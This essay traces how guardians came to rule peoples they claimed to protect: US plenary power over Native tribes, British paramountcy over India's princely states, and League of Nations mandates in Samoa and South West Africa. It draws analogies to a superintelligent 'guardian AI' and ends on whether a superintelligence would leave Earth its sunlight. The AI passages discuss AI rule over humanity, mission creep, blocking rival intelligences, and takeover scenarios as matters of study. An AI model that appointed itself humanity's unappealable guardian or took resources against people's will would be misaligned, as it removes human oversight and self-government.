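Georgia ignored the ruling, and Jackson did nothing to enforce it. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, widespread criticism of the missionaries' imprisonment led the governor to press them to accept a pardon, and they left prison in January 1833. The Cherokees still lost their land. In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees without authority from their government signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the whole territory for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma.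 The principal chief, John Ross, protested with a petition signed by thousands, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers forced out those who had stayed. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 Cherokees died in the camps and on the journey.

### How Congress moved the line

In 1881 a Lakota man named Crow Dog shot and killed a chief, Spotted Tail, on a reservation in Dakota Territory. The two families settled the matter by Lakota custom, with a payment of $600, eight horses and a blanket. Federal prosecutors charged Crow Dog with murder anyway, and a territorial court sentenced him to hang. In *Ex parte Crow Dog* (1883), the Supreme Court freed him because Congress had never clearly given federal courts power over crimes between Indians on their own land.

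Many Americans were outraged that a killer had gone free, and in 1885 Congress passed the Major Crimes Act without giving the tribes a say. The act gave federal courts jurisdiction over murder and six other serious crimes between Indians on reservations. Two men accused of a killing on a Californian reservation challenged it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Kagama* (1886). The Court could not find the necessary power in the Constitution's clause on trade with the tribes, so it based the power on the tribes' weakness, which it admitted was largely the government's doing. It reasoned that from this weakness "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power".

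The mandate in Libya grew by similar reasoning, since the coalition's duty to protect civilians came to include removing a government. *Kagama* is more troubling because the federal government had helped create the weakness that justified its new power. But the Court had a point about the need for protection, since the people of the surrounding states were often, as it observed, the tribes' "deadliest enemies". This was true of Georgia.

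Congress stopped making treaties with the tribes in 1871, so it no longer needed even their nominal agreement. The General Allotment Act of 1887 allowed the president to break up reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and the government opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Many families then lost their plots through debt, unpaid taxes or fraud. Indian land shrank by nearly two-thirds, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

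An 1867 treaty seemed to protect the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches from this policy, because it said they could give up no more land unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal negotiators produced an agreement for the tribes to sell about 2 million acres for $2 million. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, the tribes claimed almost immediately that the negotiators had defrauded them. The interior secretary reported that too few men had signed, but Congress enacted an amended version anyway.

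The Kiowa chief Lone Wolf sued, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty. According to the summary in U.S. Reports, the Court would presume that Congress had "acted in perfect good faith", and judges could not inquire into its motives. More than 50,000 settlers moved onto the land. The ruling also set off a rush to allot other reservations, according to an encyclopedia entry from Plains Humanities.

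The consent clause failed because the party it was meant to restrain could repeal it, and no judge would intervene. Courts have since placed some limits on Congress, especially over property, but have never overturned the case, as EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes. Congress may now have to pay for land it takes, but the courts will not make it give the land back. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money, which has grown with interest to more than a billion dollars, because they want the land.

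### Reorganisation, termination and self-determination

In 1934 Congress ended allotment with the Indian Reorganization Act, which helped tribes set up governments and recover some land. Unusually, it let each tribe vote on whether to come under the law, and 181 accepted while 77 refused. But the Interior Department counted eligible voters who did not vote as voting yes until Congress changed the rule. The interior secretary also had to approve the new constitutions, many of which followed a federal template.

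Less than twenty years later, federal policy reversed. In a 1953 resolution, Congress declared that it should end the tribes' special status as soon as possible. Over the next decade or so, it "terminated" more than a hundred tribes and bands, ending their federal services and in most cases breaking up their land. Another 1953 law gave several states jurisdiction over reservations without asking the tribes.

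The Menominee of Wisconsin had a forest, a sawmill and several million dollars in the US Treasury. Senator Arthur Watkins, the leading advocate of ending tribes' federal status, told them they could not have their own money unless they accepted this "termination", and their general council voted for it by 169 to 5. After termination took effect in 1961, their hospital closed and their former reservation became the poorest county in the state. Menominee activists lobbied Congress for years, and in 1973 it restored the tribe's status.

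By then President Nixon had rejected termination. The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 lets a tribe take over a federal programme, such as a clinic or a police force, along with the money the government would have spent on it. Tribes now run more than half of the Indian Health Service by budget. This policy has lasted half a century, longer than the two before it, but Congress could still repeal it.

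### From McGirt to the present

The Muscogee (Creek) Nation received its land in what is now Oklahoma after its removal from the South in the 1830s. Congress later allotted the reservation, and for more than a century Oklahoma acted as though it no longer existed. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the reservation still existed because Congress had never passed a law ending it. Courts soon reached the same conclusion about neighbouring reservations, so most of eastern Oklahoma, including much of Tulsa, is Indian country for purposes of criminal law. In one case summarised in Justia's *U.S. 10th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, a state court threw out a tribal member's conviction for a killing on the Chickasaw reservation, and a federal jury then convicted him.

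The McGirt ruling gave the tribes much more work. The Choctaw courts' caseload has grown by 1,000 per cent, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

Two years after *McGirt*, with Amy Coney Barrett in Ruth Bader Ginsburg's seat, the Court ruled five to four in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) that states may prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Lawyers had generally thought that only the federal government had this power, and the ruling extended it to the states without a new law or any tribe's consent. The majority treated Indian country as part of the surrounding state, and the dissenters accused it of abandoning *Worcester*.

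Environmental regulation in Oklahoma shows how quickly authority over tribal land can shift. In 2005 Congress added a clause to a transport funding law that allowed the state to take over federal environmental programmes on tribal land. *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma* (Wild, 2026) reports that the state invoked the clause after *McGirt* to claim 26 programmes, including those for clean air and safe drinking water. The first Trump administration approved the request in 2020, and the Biden administration withdrew that approval the next year. In January 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency approved the request again, on condition that the state consult the tribes, but it dropped the condition in May. The Pawnee Nation sued and lost by two votes to one in October 2026, so Oklahoma regulates the tribes' air and water and does not have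 to consult them.

Other disputes are still open. On 17 November 2026, an appeals court heard arguments on whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation (Pablo, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*, 2026). In a second case that day, the Muscogee Nation argued that it has criminal jurisdiction over Native Americans who are not its members (Pablo, *U.S. appeals court questions Tulsa DA over non-Muscogee jurisdiction*, 2026). The state legislature had given district attorneys $500,000 for that dispute, according to a headline listed in the National Indian Law Library's *Indian Law Bulletins* (2026).

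Plenary power can also protect tribes. In the 1970s, surveys found that agencies and courts had separated at least a quarter of Native children from their families, and in 1978 Congress passed the Indian Child Welfare Act, which directs state courts to prefer relatives and tribal homes. Texas and several would-be adoptive parents argued that Congress had no authority to pass it. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two, relying on Congress's broad power over Indian affairs. It did not decide whether the act discriminates by race, because nobody in the case had standing to raise the question. On 5 October 2026 the Court refused to hear another challenge. If it abolished plenary power, as some of the tribes' defenders would like, the tribes would lose one of their main protections against the states.

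The federal government also decides which groups count as tribes. The Interior Department recognised the Chinook Indian Nation of Washington State in January 2001 and reversed its decision eighteen months later. When the Chinook sued, the courts held that recognition was a political question that they could not decide, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in March 2026, according to the Tribal Supreme Court Project's *Memorandum Update of Selected Cases During the October Term 2025* (2026). Congress granted the Lumbee of North Carolina full recognition in a defence bill in December 2025.

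### What tribal control has achieved

Who runs a reservation appears to affect its economy, which suggests that self-rule can matter even under someone else's framework. The Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development has studied the effects of tribal control since the late 1980s. Its founders, Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt, wrote in *Sovereignty and Nation-Building* (1998) that they could not find one case of sustained economic development in which anyone but the tribe made the major decisions.

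One of the project's studies covered 75 tribes with large forests. Some had taken over forestry jobs under the 1975 act, while others still relied mostly on federal foresters. As jobs moved from federal to tribal foresters, productivity rose and the tribes got better prices for their timber. Federal foresters earn the same salary however well the timber sells, whereas tribal foresters work for the people who own the trees. However, tribes that were already well run may have been more likely to take over the work, which could explain part of the difference.

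In *American Indians on Reservations* (2005), Jonathan Taylor and Kalt compared the 1990 and 2000 censuses. After inflation, income per person rose by 36 per cent among Indians on reservations with casinos, by 21 per cent on those without, and by 11 per cent in the United States as a whole. Casinos therefore cannot explain all of the growth. The gap in dollars between reservations without casinos and the country as a whole still widened, because reservation incomes started much lower. On round figures close to those of the time, a 21 per cent rise on $6,000 is $1,260, while an 11 per cent rise on $19,000 is $2,090. Taylor and Kalt calculated that at the 1990s rates, reservations would need about half a century to catch up. Comparing two censuses also cannot separate the effect of tribal control from other changes during the decade.

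The economists Terry Anderson and Dominic Parker (2008) compared reservations that Congress had put under state courts with those that kept their own jurisdiction. Between 1969 and 1999, income per person grew about 30 percentage points more on the reservations under state courts. They argue that this happened because outside lenders and investors trust state courts to enforce contracts. This finding seriously challenges the view that more sovereignty always makes people better off. But it doesn't show that Congress was right to impose state courts, because a tribe that wants investors can agree to let state courts hear its business disputes, and many do.

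The design of an imposed framework can also have very long-lasting effects. In the nineteenth century the government often put several independent bands on one reservation. Christian Dippel (2014) found that these reservations are about 30 per cent poorer today than others, even compared with others of the same tribe. The gap seems to have opened mostly after the tribes gained more control over their own affairs, which suggests that self-rule works worse when outsiders have chosen who must govern together.

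The evidence is strong enough to conclude that decisions made inside a framework can matter. Tribal control changed who got jobs, how much timber sold for and where children grew up, even though Congress could have ended that control at any time.

### Voice over the framework

Congress made all Native Americans citizens in 1924, although some nations objected that they already had their own citizenship. Arizona and New Mexico kept many Native Americans from voting until 1948, and Utah until 1957. Voting gives each Native person the same small share of control over Congress as other Americans, the kind of control that Pettit asks for. But a tribe has no vote of its own, and Native Americans, who are between 1 and 3 per cent of the population depending on who is counted, rely for their protection on laws that most voters never think about.

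District lines can weaken even that share. The Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians proved at trial that North Dakota's legislative map violated the Voting Rights Act, but an appeals court ruled that private plaintiffs could not bring such a suit. According to the Tribal Supreme Court Project's memorandum, the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2026 and sent the case back to be reconsidered in light of *Louisiana v. Callais*, a new decision that made such claims harder to win.

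Seven Native Americans, two of them senators, will sit in the Congress that opens in January 2027, according to the National Congress of American Indians' *Seven Native American and Alaska Native Members to Serve* (2026). This is a record number, and they will make up about 1.3 per cent of the 535 voting members. All seven represent states or districts where most voters are not Native.

Tribes have often achieved more by lobbying than one would expect from their small numbers. Lobbying helped to end the termination policy, and in October 2026 the president signed laws that improved the Crow Tribe's water settlement and put federal land into trust for the Lower Elwha Klallam Tribe. Tribes care a great deal about such laws, and few other Americans oppose them. Tribes have a much harder time when a state or an industry wants the same land or water.

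Tribes have had mixed results in the Supreme Court. Tribal interests lost 82 per cent of their cases there in the ten terms before 2001. That year, NCAI and the Native American Rights Fund set up the Tribal Supreme Court Project to coordinate their lawyers. Tribal interests won 70 per cent in the terms from 2015 to 2024, according to the project's own report, quoted in Turtle Talk's *Fletcher in SCOTUSBlog*. Better coordination probably helped, but tribes still lost nine of eleven cases between 2006 and 2016. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Court in 2017 and wrote the *McGirt* opinion, contributed much to the later improvement.

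The Court also chooses which cases it hears, and it accepts about 1 per cent of petitions, according to Melody McCoy, a lawyer for the Native American Rights Fund, in *Supreme Court rejects Indian law cases amid U.S. government shutdown* (2025). It decided no Indian law case on the merits in its last two terms, which had not happened since before 1970. In April 2026 it declined to hear the case of Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who works for her nation and lives on its reservation. Oklahoma still taxes her income, because its highest court ruled that *McGirt* did not settle the matter.

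Article 7 of the Treaty of New Echota entitles the Cherokees to a delegate in the House of Representatives "whenever Congress shall make provision for the same". In 2019 the Cherokee Nation named its first delegate, Kimberly Teehee. If seated, she could speak, introduce bills and vote in committee, but not vote on final passage, like the delegates from Puerto Rico and Washington, DC.

The House Rules Committee held a hearing in November 2022 but took no vote. Sceptics asked whether Cherokees would be represented twice, since they already vote for a member of Congress, and whether the House could seat a delegate alone or needed a law. The United Keetoowah Band, another Cherokee tribe, also claims the right to a delegate. These questions have possible answers, but the House has no deadline for settling them and has still not seated Teehee. NCAI's list of members for January 2027 includes no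 Cherokee delegate. The Cherokees gave up their homeland under that treaty 191 years ago, and Congress can keep them waiting for the promised seat because the treaty relies on Congress to provide it.

### From Congress to a guardian AI

Much of this history happened because Americans wanted the land. Georgia wanted Cherokee farms, and settlers wanted the Kiowas' pasture. An aligned guardian would not covet what people have, and even an AI that did might give up little by leaving them their planet. A later section gives the calculation.

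Greed was not the only motive. Many reformers who backed allotment sincerely believed private farms would rescue Native people from poverty. They also supported boarding schools that took children from their families and punished them for speaking their own languages. Senator Watkins compared termination to Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation. All of them were sure they knew what was good for the tribes, and nothing required them to ask. A guardian with good intentions but a mistaken idea of what is good for people could do similar harm. Yudkowsky's plan to act on people's extrapolated wishes would give it the same excuse for overruling what they actually said.

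The tribes also benefited because their guardian's power was divided. They could appeal to the federal government against a state, to the courts against an agency, and to a new president against the last one's decisions. This did not help them in 1832, when the Supreme Court ruled for the Cherokees and the president would not act, but over two centuries it gave them many second chances. A single superintelligence that did its own judging and enforcing would leave people with no other body to appeal to. Neyman's division of the work between separate systems would be closer to the American arrangement, but only if those systems could really disagree.

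American officials answer to newspapers, voters and judges, so tribes could shame and sue them. The Menominee won back federal recognition this way. A superintelligence need not fear embarrassment or elections. If it were aligned, it might listen to a good argument more readily than Congress has, but people would still be relying on its kindness, as Chief Justice Marshall said the tribes relied on the kindness of the federal government.

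Under the Indian canons of construction, American judges are supposed to read an unclear treaty or law in the tribes' favour and to require plain words before concluding that Congress has taken something away. *McGirt* relied on the requirement for plain words to uphold a promise that officials had ignored for more than a century. Designers could copy this safeguard by having a guardian leave every doubtful case to humans. That would slow mission creep through interpretation, but the guardian would sometimes have to take a frightening risk, such as leaving alone a laboratory that might be making a weapon.

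The effect of the canons depends on who applies them. The dissenting judge in the Pawnee case thought his colleagues had failed to follow the canons, and the Pawnee could appeal only to other federal judges. Officials of the United States always make the final decision on what the country owes a tribe. Peoples under the League of Nations mandates could at least petition a commission in Geneva, most of whose members came from countries that did not rule them.

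## Protectorates and League of Nations mandates

British officials gained power over India's princes mostly by deciding what old treaties meant, whereas Congress took much of its power over American tribes openly, by passing laws. The treaties promised many princes control of their internal affairs, but no outside body judged whether Britain kept its word. After the First World War, the League of Nations set up a commission to monitor the countries that ruled some conquered peoples.

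### The princely states

Britain never directly ruled about two-fifths of India. The Indian States Committee (1929), a British inquiry usually called the Butler Committee, counted 562 princely states there. The largest, Hyderabad, had 12.5 million people, and the smallest covered a few acres. In the larger states the princes taxed, judged and policed their own subjects. Britain defended the states, handled their foreign relations and forbade them to make war, even on one another. It called this supremacy paramountcy. Neyman's night watchman would have a role similar to Britain's.

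In an 1800 treaty with Hyderabad, the East India Company, which then ran British India, declared that it had "no manner of concern" with the relatives, subjects or servants of the Nizam, the state's ruler. In 1804 it pressured him into appointing its choice of chief minister. In 1815 it interfered because his sons were violently resisting his orders. By 1820 farmers were leaving Hyderabad to escape misrule and famine prices, and the Company appointed British officers to supervise the districts.

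Britain's promise to protect Indian princes gave it a reason to intervene in their states. A prince had less to fear from his subjects if British troops would defend him against a rebellion, so Britain shared the blame for how he treated them. The Viceroy governed India for the Crown, and in the 1870s he made this argument to the ruler of Baroda, who had objected to an inquiry into his government. The Viceroy refused to use British troops "to protect any one in a course of wrong-doing", and Britain deposed the ruler in 1875. The argument is sound and applies to any guardian that prevents invasions and coups.

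### Reading's letter and the Butler Committee

In 1853 the Nizam of Hyderabad placed the rich cotton districts of Berar under British administration to settle debts for troops that Britain kept in his state. In 1902 Britain induced a later Nizam to lease it the districts in perpetuity. The next Nizam, Osman Ali Khan, asked for them back in 1923. He argued that, except in foreign affairs, he was as independent in Hyderabad as the British government was in British India.

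The Viceroy, Lord Reading, replied on 27 March 1926 that British supremacy is "not based only upon treaties and engagements, but exists independently of them". He wrote that Britain could intervene in a state when imperial interests or the welfare of its people required it. Britain also had the right to decide every dispute between a state and itself, and a court of arbitration could only advise. Reading explained that he had to correct the Nizam because people might later take his silence for agreement.

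In 1925 a minister told the House of Commons that rulers such as the Nizam were generally free to appoint their own ministers (Hansard, 1925). A year later the viceroy, Lord Reading, put British officers in charge of Hyderabad's revenue and police and reserved a right to approve future members of the Nizam's executive council. Purushotham's *From Raj to Republic* describes British paramountcy as a political fact that the law did not constrain.

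Reading's letter alarmed the other princes, who asked for an inquiry into their position. Their lawyers argued before the Butler Committee that a state kept every power it had not agreed to give up, and that Britain had to prove any such agreement. They also argued that paramountcy covered only foreign affairs and security.

The committee agreed that the treaties still bound Britain but rejected most of the rest. It thought long practice, or "usage", had legitimately extended paramountcy beyond the treaties. It quoted a government statement of 1877 that a practice could override a document if the party harmed by the practice had acquiesced in it for long enough. A state might therefore have weakened its own rights by letting one intrusion pass, even if it had protested against others. Protesting did not help much either. The government had agreed in 1920 to appoint independent commissions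 for such disputes, but by 1929 it had not appointed one.

The committee tried to define the limits of paramountcy but gave up, concluding that "Paramountcy must remain paramount". It pointed out that Britain had actively interfered in only eighteen cases in ten years and had stripped only three rulers of their powers. Some interventions had clearly done good, such as suppressing infanticide and the burning of widows, and organising famine relief. Most princes were therefore fairly free by the standard of non-interference, but not by the republican standard, because the committee let each Viceroy decide when to intervene. It approvingly quoted the jurist John Westlake, who wrote that in India "an acknowledged supreme will decides every question which arises".

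The princes' subjects had even less say. The committee declined to hear associations that claimed to represent them, though it accepted written statements. Most princes were autocrats, and Britain had promised autonomy to them, not to the people they ruled. A guardian that leaves every existing government alone could make the same mistake of protecting rulers' autonomy instead of their subjects' self-rule.

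### What happened when Britain left

The princes' greatest fear was that Britain would hand its power over them to an elected Indian government. The committee thought Britain should not do so without their consent. In 1947 Britain gave up that power instead of transferring it, but did so in a way that ruined the princes. The UK Parliament's *Indian Independence Act 1947* ended the Crown's supremacy over the states and, in the same clause, every treaty with them and every obligation to them, which left the princes with neither a legal superior nor a protector.

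India at first asked the princes within its borders to give up only defence, foreign affairs and communications, and promised that they would keep their internal autonomy. All but a handful had signed on these terms by independence in August 1947. Indian officials then persuaded them to give up their states in return for pensions. They merged 216 states into neighbouring provinces and placed another 275 in larger units, most of them new unions of states, according to Geographic Insights (2021). The process was nearly complete by the end of 1949. India abolished the pensions in 1971.

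The Nizam insisted on independence and appealed to the United Nations. India replied that Hyderabad was not a state and had no right to be heard. The Indian army invaded on 13 September 1948, while the Security Council was deciding whether to take up the appeal, and won in five days. A team sent by India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, estimated that 27,000 to 40,000 people died during and after the invasion, most of them Muslims.

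Hyderabad's delegates at the United Nations admitted that their state had had "no international life" under the British. Britain had conducted all of Hyderabad's foreign relations, so the state had no allies when Britain left. But most of the Nizam's subjects had never had a vote until India's first general election, in the winter of 1951–52, so the end of the state's autonomy gave them more influence over their government.

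### The League's commission

During the First World War the Allies captured Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces, and the countries that occupied the colonies wanted to annex them. American opposition and a worldwide revolt against colonial rule made that impossible. The 1919 peace conference instead left the conquerors in charge but made them answer to the new League of Nations.

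The terms are in Article 22 of the League's founding treaty, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*. Its drafters described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" would exercise "tutelage" over them on the League's behalf. Seven powers, known as mandatories, received fourteen territories in three classes:

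| Class | Territories | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, Palestine and Transjordan | Provisionally independent, with a mandatory to advise them until they could stand alone |
| B | Most of Germany's African colonies | Direct rule by the mandatory, with bans on abuses such as the slave trade and equal trading rights for League members |
| C | South West Africa and Germany's Pacific islands | Rule under the mandatory's own laws, as an integral part of its territory |

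Only the class A terms mentioned a time when tutelage would end.

The Permanent Mandates Commission, made up mostly of former colonial officials, first met in Geneva in October 1921. Each mandatory sent it an annual report and a representative to answer questions, and the Commission then advised the League's Council, where Britain and France had permanent seats. Inhabitants could send petitions, but only through the government they were complaining about. The Commission could not visit a territory to check a report, and it could not order a mandatory to do anything.

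### Western Samoa

New Zealand took Western Samoa from Germany in August 1914. Four years later, New Zealand officials let a ship carrying influenza dock there, and about 8,000 people died, roughly a fifth of the population. The League confirmed New Zealand's class C mandate in December 1920. A 1947 official report held by the National Library of New Zealand notes that nobody had formally consulted the residents, and that neither Article 22 nor the mandate explicitly made self-government a goal.

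George Richardson, who administered the territory from 1923 to 1928, banished chiefs who defied him, including Tupua Tamasese Lealofi, whom he banished in 1924 for failing to remove a hibiscus hedge from his own land. Samoans responded by organising the Mau, a non-violent movement for self-government. One of its leaders was Olaf Nelson, a rich merchant with a Swedish father and a Samoan mother. New Zealand law classed him as European. In 1927 New Zealand's parliament gave the administrator power to deport Europeans without trial, and Nelson was soon exiled.

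Susan Pedersen, a historian of the mandates, told Shenk in *Booked*, an interview series in *Dissent*, that about 90 per cent of Samoan men signed petitions for self-government. New Zealand's government forwarded a Samoan petition to Geneva in May 1928, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Samoan Petition* (1928). Nelson went there for the Commission's June session, at which Samoa was the most important item. The Press Association's *Samoan Mandate* reported that he had no standing to be heard, though Richardson, the man he was complaining about, was to attend. According to an account in NZETC, a New Zealand archive of historical texts, Lord Lugard, the Commission's British member, tried to get his colleagues to agree not to meet Nelson privately. They refused, but they sided with New Zealand. Their report, also in NZETC, regretted that Richardson had lacked "sufficient means to enforce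 the law".

Nelson concluded that annexation would have been better than a mandate. In a passage preserved by NZETC, he argued that annexed people at least gain the rights of citizens, while people under a mandate could not vote in the country that ruled them or get a hearing before the body that supervised it.

On 28 December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession in Apia, the capital, killing as many as eleven Samoans, including Tamasese. A policeman also died. New Zealand then outlawed the Mau and sent marines after its members. The men hid in the bush, and women took over the movement. Samoans kept petitioning Geneva, but relief came from a New Zealand election in which they had no vote. The Labour Party, which had sympathised with the Mau, won power in 1935 and let Nelson come home the next year.

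After the Second World War, Western Samoa became a United Nations trust territory. The new Trusteeship Council could hear petitioners in person and send missions to the territory, and the UN Charter named self-government or independence as the goal. When Samoan leaders asked for self-government, the Council sent a mission in 1947. Samoans voted for independence in May 1961, and Western Samoa became independent on 1 January 1962. The Council's stronger supervision contributed to this, but by then New Zealand's government was also much more willing to leave.

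### South West Africa

South Africa received the former German colony of South West Africa as a class C mandate. In 1922 its forces bombed the Bondelswarts, a small community that had rebelled partly over a tax on dogs, and killed about a hundred people. The outcry helped force the mandatory powers to start submitting the reports to Geneva that they had been putting off. The Permanent Mandates Commission criticised South Africa but could not punish it.

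When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa asked the United Nations for permission to absorb the territory. The General Assembly refused. South Africa then declined to place the territory under the Trusteeship Council, and in 1949 it stopped sending reports. It argued that its duty to report had ended with the League.

The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in an advisory opinion in July 1950. It held that the mandate was still in force, that South Africa had to report to the United Nations, and that it could not change the territory's status on its own. South Africa ignored the opinion, which was not binding. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, then sued for a binding judgment. After nearly six years the judges split seven to seven, and in July 1966 the president's casting vote decided that the two countries had no legal right to bring the case. The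 territory's inhabitants could not sue because only states can bring cases before the court.

In October 1966 the General Assembly declared South Africa's mandate over South West Africa at an end. In June 1971 the International Court of Justice advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa's presence there was illegal and that it had to leave. The judges reasoned that the meaning of the "sacred trust" had developed since 1919 and now required self-determination. The Butler Committee had also held that the meaning of an old agreement changed with circumstances. In India that approach steadily enlarged the guardian's powers because the guardian did the interpreting, while in South West Africa an independent court used it to enlarge the ward's rights.

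But the Court had no means of removing South Africa. SWAPO, the territory's main liberation movement, had begun an armed struggle in 1966. The Nation's *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face* notes that independence took a civil war and almost twenty more years. South Africa agreed to leave in 1988, in a settlement that also required Cuban troops to withdraw from Angola. The United Nations supervised an election in 1989, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, nearly seventy years after the mandate began.

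### Whether the supervision mattered

The Soviet Union dismissed the mandates as a cover for imperialism. In his 1934 doctoral thesis, the American scholar Ralph Bunche compared French Togo, a mandate, with the neighbouring French colony of Dahomey and found little practical difference. The historian Michael Callahan, who studied the British and French mandates in Africa, was more favourable and thought League oversight had restrained both governments.

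In the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), Pedersen agrees with the sceptics that mandates were not, as a rule, governed better than colonies. She thinks the system mattered because it made colonial rule a subject of international argument. The mandatory powers had expected their reports to show the world how well they governed. But when Syrians, Samoans and the people of South West Africa rose up, the League had to investigate, and their grievances became known around the world. Governments that had crushed a revolt were still losing the diplomatic argument.

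Publicity sometimes changed what governments did as well as what they said. Pedersen compared League and British files on child slavery in Hong Kong, a colony rather than a mandate, and found that Britain introduced legislation partly to fend off League interference. Britain gave Iraq independence in 1932, partly because international oversight had become such a burden. But the Royal Air Force kept control of Iraq's airfields, and British-dominated companies kept its oil. The Commission doubted that this was real independence and did not want to approve it. The legal scholar Antony Anghie calls the result "damaged" sovereignty. Iraqi nationalists accepted it because they were offered no other kind.

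The Samoan evidence fits Bunche's view, since the supervisor approved the repression. South West Africa is the best evidence for Pedersen's view. Because South Africa had accepted a mandate instead of annexing the territory, the General Assembly could later revoke the mandate and the Court could interpret it. The supervision hardly protected anyone in 1922, but it kept the question of the territory's future open for seventy years.

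The League's supervision was strongest when a powerful country had its own reasons to support it. Germany, which had lost its colonies, joined in 1926 and insisted that the mandatory powers were not sovereign in their territories. Its diplomats privately admitted that they would have argued differently if Germany still had colonies. After Germany left, the Commission's work no longer went to the League's full Assembly, where the press had followed it. A human commission overseeing a superintelligent guardian could publish its findings, but if the guardian had prevented all rivals, no outside power could put pressure on it.

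### Who decides when the ward is ready

Article 22 presented tutelage as temporary, like childhood, but in practice the guardians, or people like them, decided when a people was ready to govern itself. By Pedersen's account, Samoa under the mandate had representative institutions, a working economy and near-universal literacy. Most of the Commission still thought Samoans unready to govern themselves, which she attributes mainly to race. The Spanish member, Leopoldo Palacios, disagreed. He thought that "agitators" would become ordinary politicians once they held office, but nobody could test this while the guardian refused to let them hold it. Pedersen told Shenk that a commitment to protect a people can slide into keeping them weak enough to need protection.

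Setting a fixed date for independence avoids having to judge whether a territory is ready for it. In 1949 the United Nations gave Italy ten years to prepare its former colony of Somalia for independence. Somalia became independent in July 1960, slightly ahead of schedule, but its elected government fell to a coup nine years later. A deadline can therefore end a guardian's rule without ensuring that the next government will last.

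Samoans and Namibians were as intelligent as the people who ruled them, and they did not need to become stronger than New Zealand or South Africa to gain independence. The two governments left because ruling had become too expensive or embarrassing, or because voters at home had changed their minds. None of these pressures would force a superintelligence to leave.

Humans could try to outgrow their guardian by enhancing their own minds or using better AIs. But most of the proposed guardians would prevent rival superintelligences, and sufficiently enhanced people might count as rivals. Neyman's watchman would keep improving itself and stay ahead of them, so a mandate that lasted until people caught up would never end. To end it, people would need a date or a vote that did not depend on their being the guardian's equals. By then they would also need working ways to keep the peace without the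 guardian, which the Nizam did not have in 1947.

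## Leaving Earth to humans: what it would cost a superintelligence

New Zealand and South Africa gave up their mandates once the burdens of ruling outweighed the benefits. According to a popular argument about AI, a superintelligence would have no reason to rule people in the first place, because space holds far more of everything it could want than Earth does. If so, people could keep Earth even if nobody had aligned the AI, and would not need a carefully designed guardian.

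Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares the common fears about AI but asks why a superintelligence that found Earth a nuisance would stay there, when the Solar System is full of asteroids, planets and moons and our galaxy has hundreds of billions of other stars. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an AI safety podcast interview, the law professor Peter Salib described a similar outcome, which he called "ignoring each other". Humans would pursue their goals with some of the world's resources and the AI would pursue its own with others, without having to cooperate. On this argument, an AI would not want our land, whereas American settlers took the tribes' land because they wanted it.

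### The price of Earth's sunlight

An AI that never touched Earth could still kill everyone on it by taking the Sun's light. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson described how an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors and capture nearly all of its energy. If a superintelligence built such a shell around the Sun, it would have to leave a gap to keep Earth alive and would lose the light that passed through.

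A superintelligence that left Earth to humans would give up the sunlight that reaches the planet, about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *r* and area π*r*². At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth's share is the ratio of these areas, (*r*/2*d*)². With *r* about 6,370 km and *d* about 150 million km, that is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

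Yudkowsky, who in 2001 had imagined Earth as a refuge inside the Sysop's space, accepts this arithmetic but denies that it is reassuring. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he applied the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth to the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, then about $170 billion. The result is $77.18, and Arnault does not give strangers that much just because it is a tiny share of his wealth.

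Arnault could easily afford a $77 cookie, but if he bought one, it would be because he wanted it. His wealth would explain very little, since people with far less money also spend $77 on things they want. If he spent money at random, he would be unlikely to buy the cookie, because he could pay for only about 2.2 billion things at that price, out of a much larger number of things he might do.

The comparison is a little unfair to the other side because, as one reader pointed out, people would be asking to keep something they already have. In his version, you founded a firm that earned $77 a year, and Arnault seized it, built it into a business earning $170 billion a year, and left you to starve unless he paid you a $77 pension. Most people would expect him to pay because they assume he has ordinary human feelings about people he has ruined, so the revised story still depends on his motives.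 Yudkowsky says that if an AI did care about people, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, which is less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

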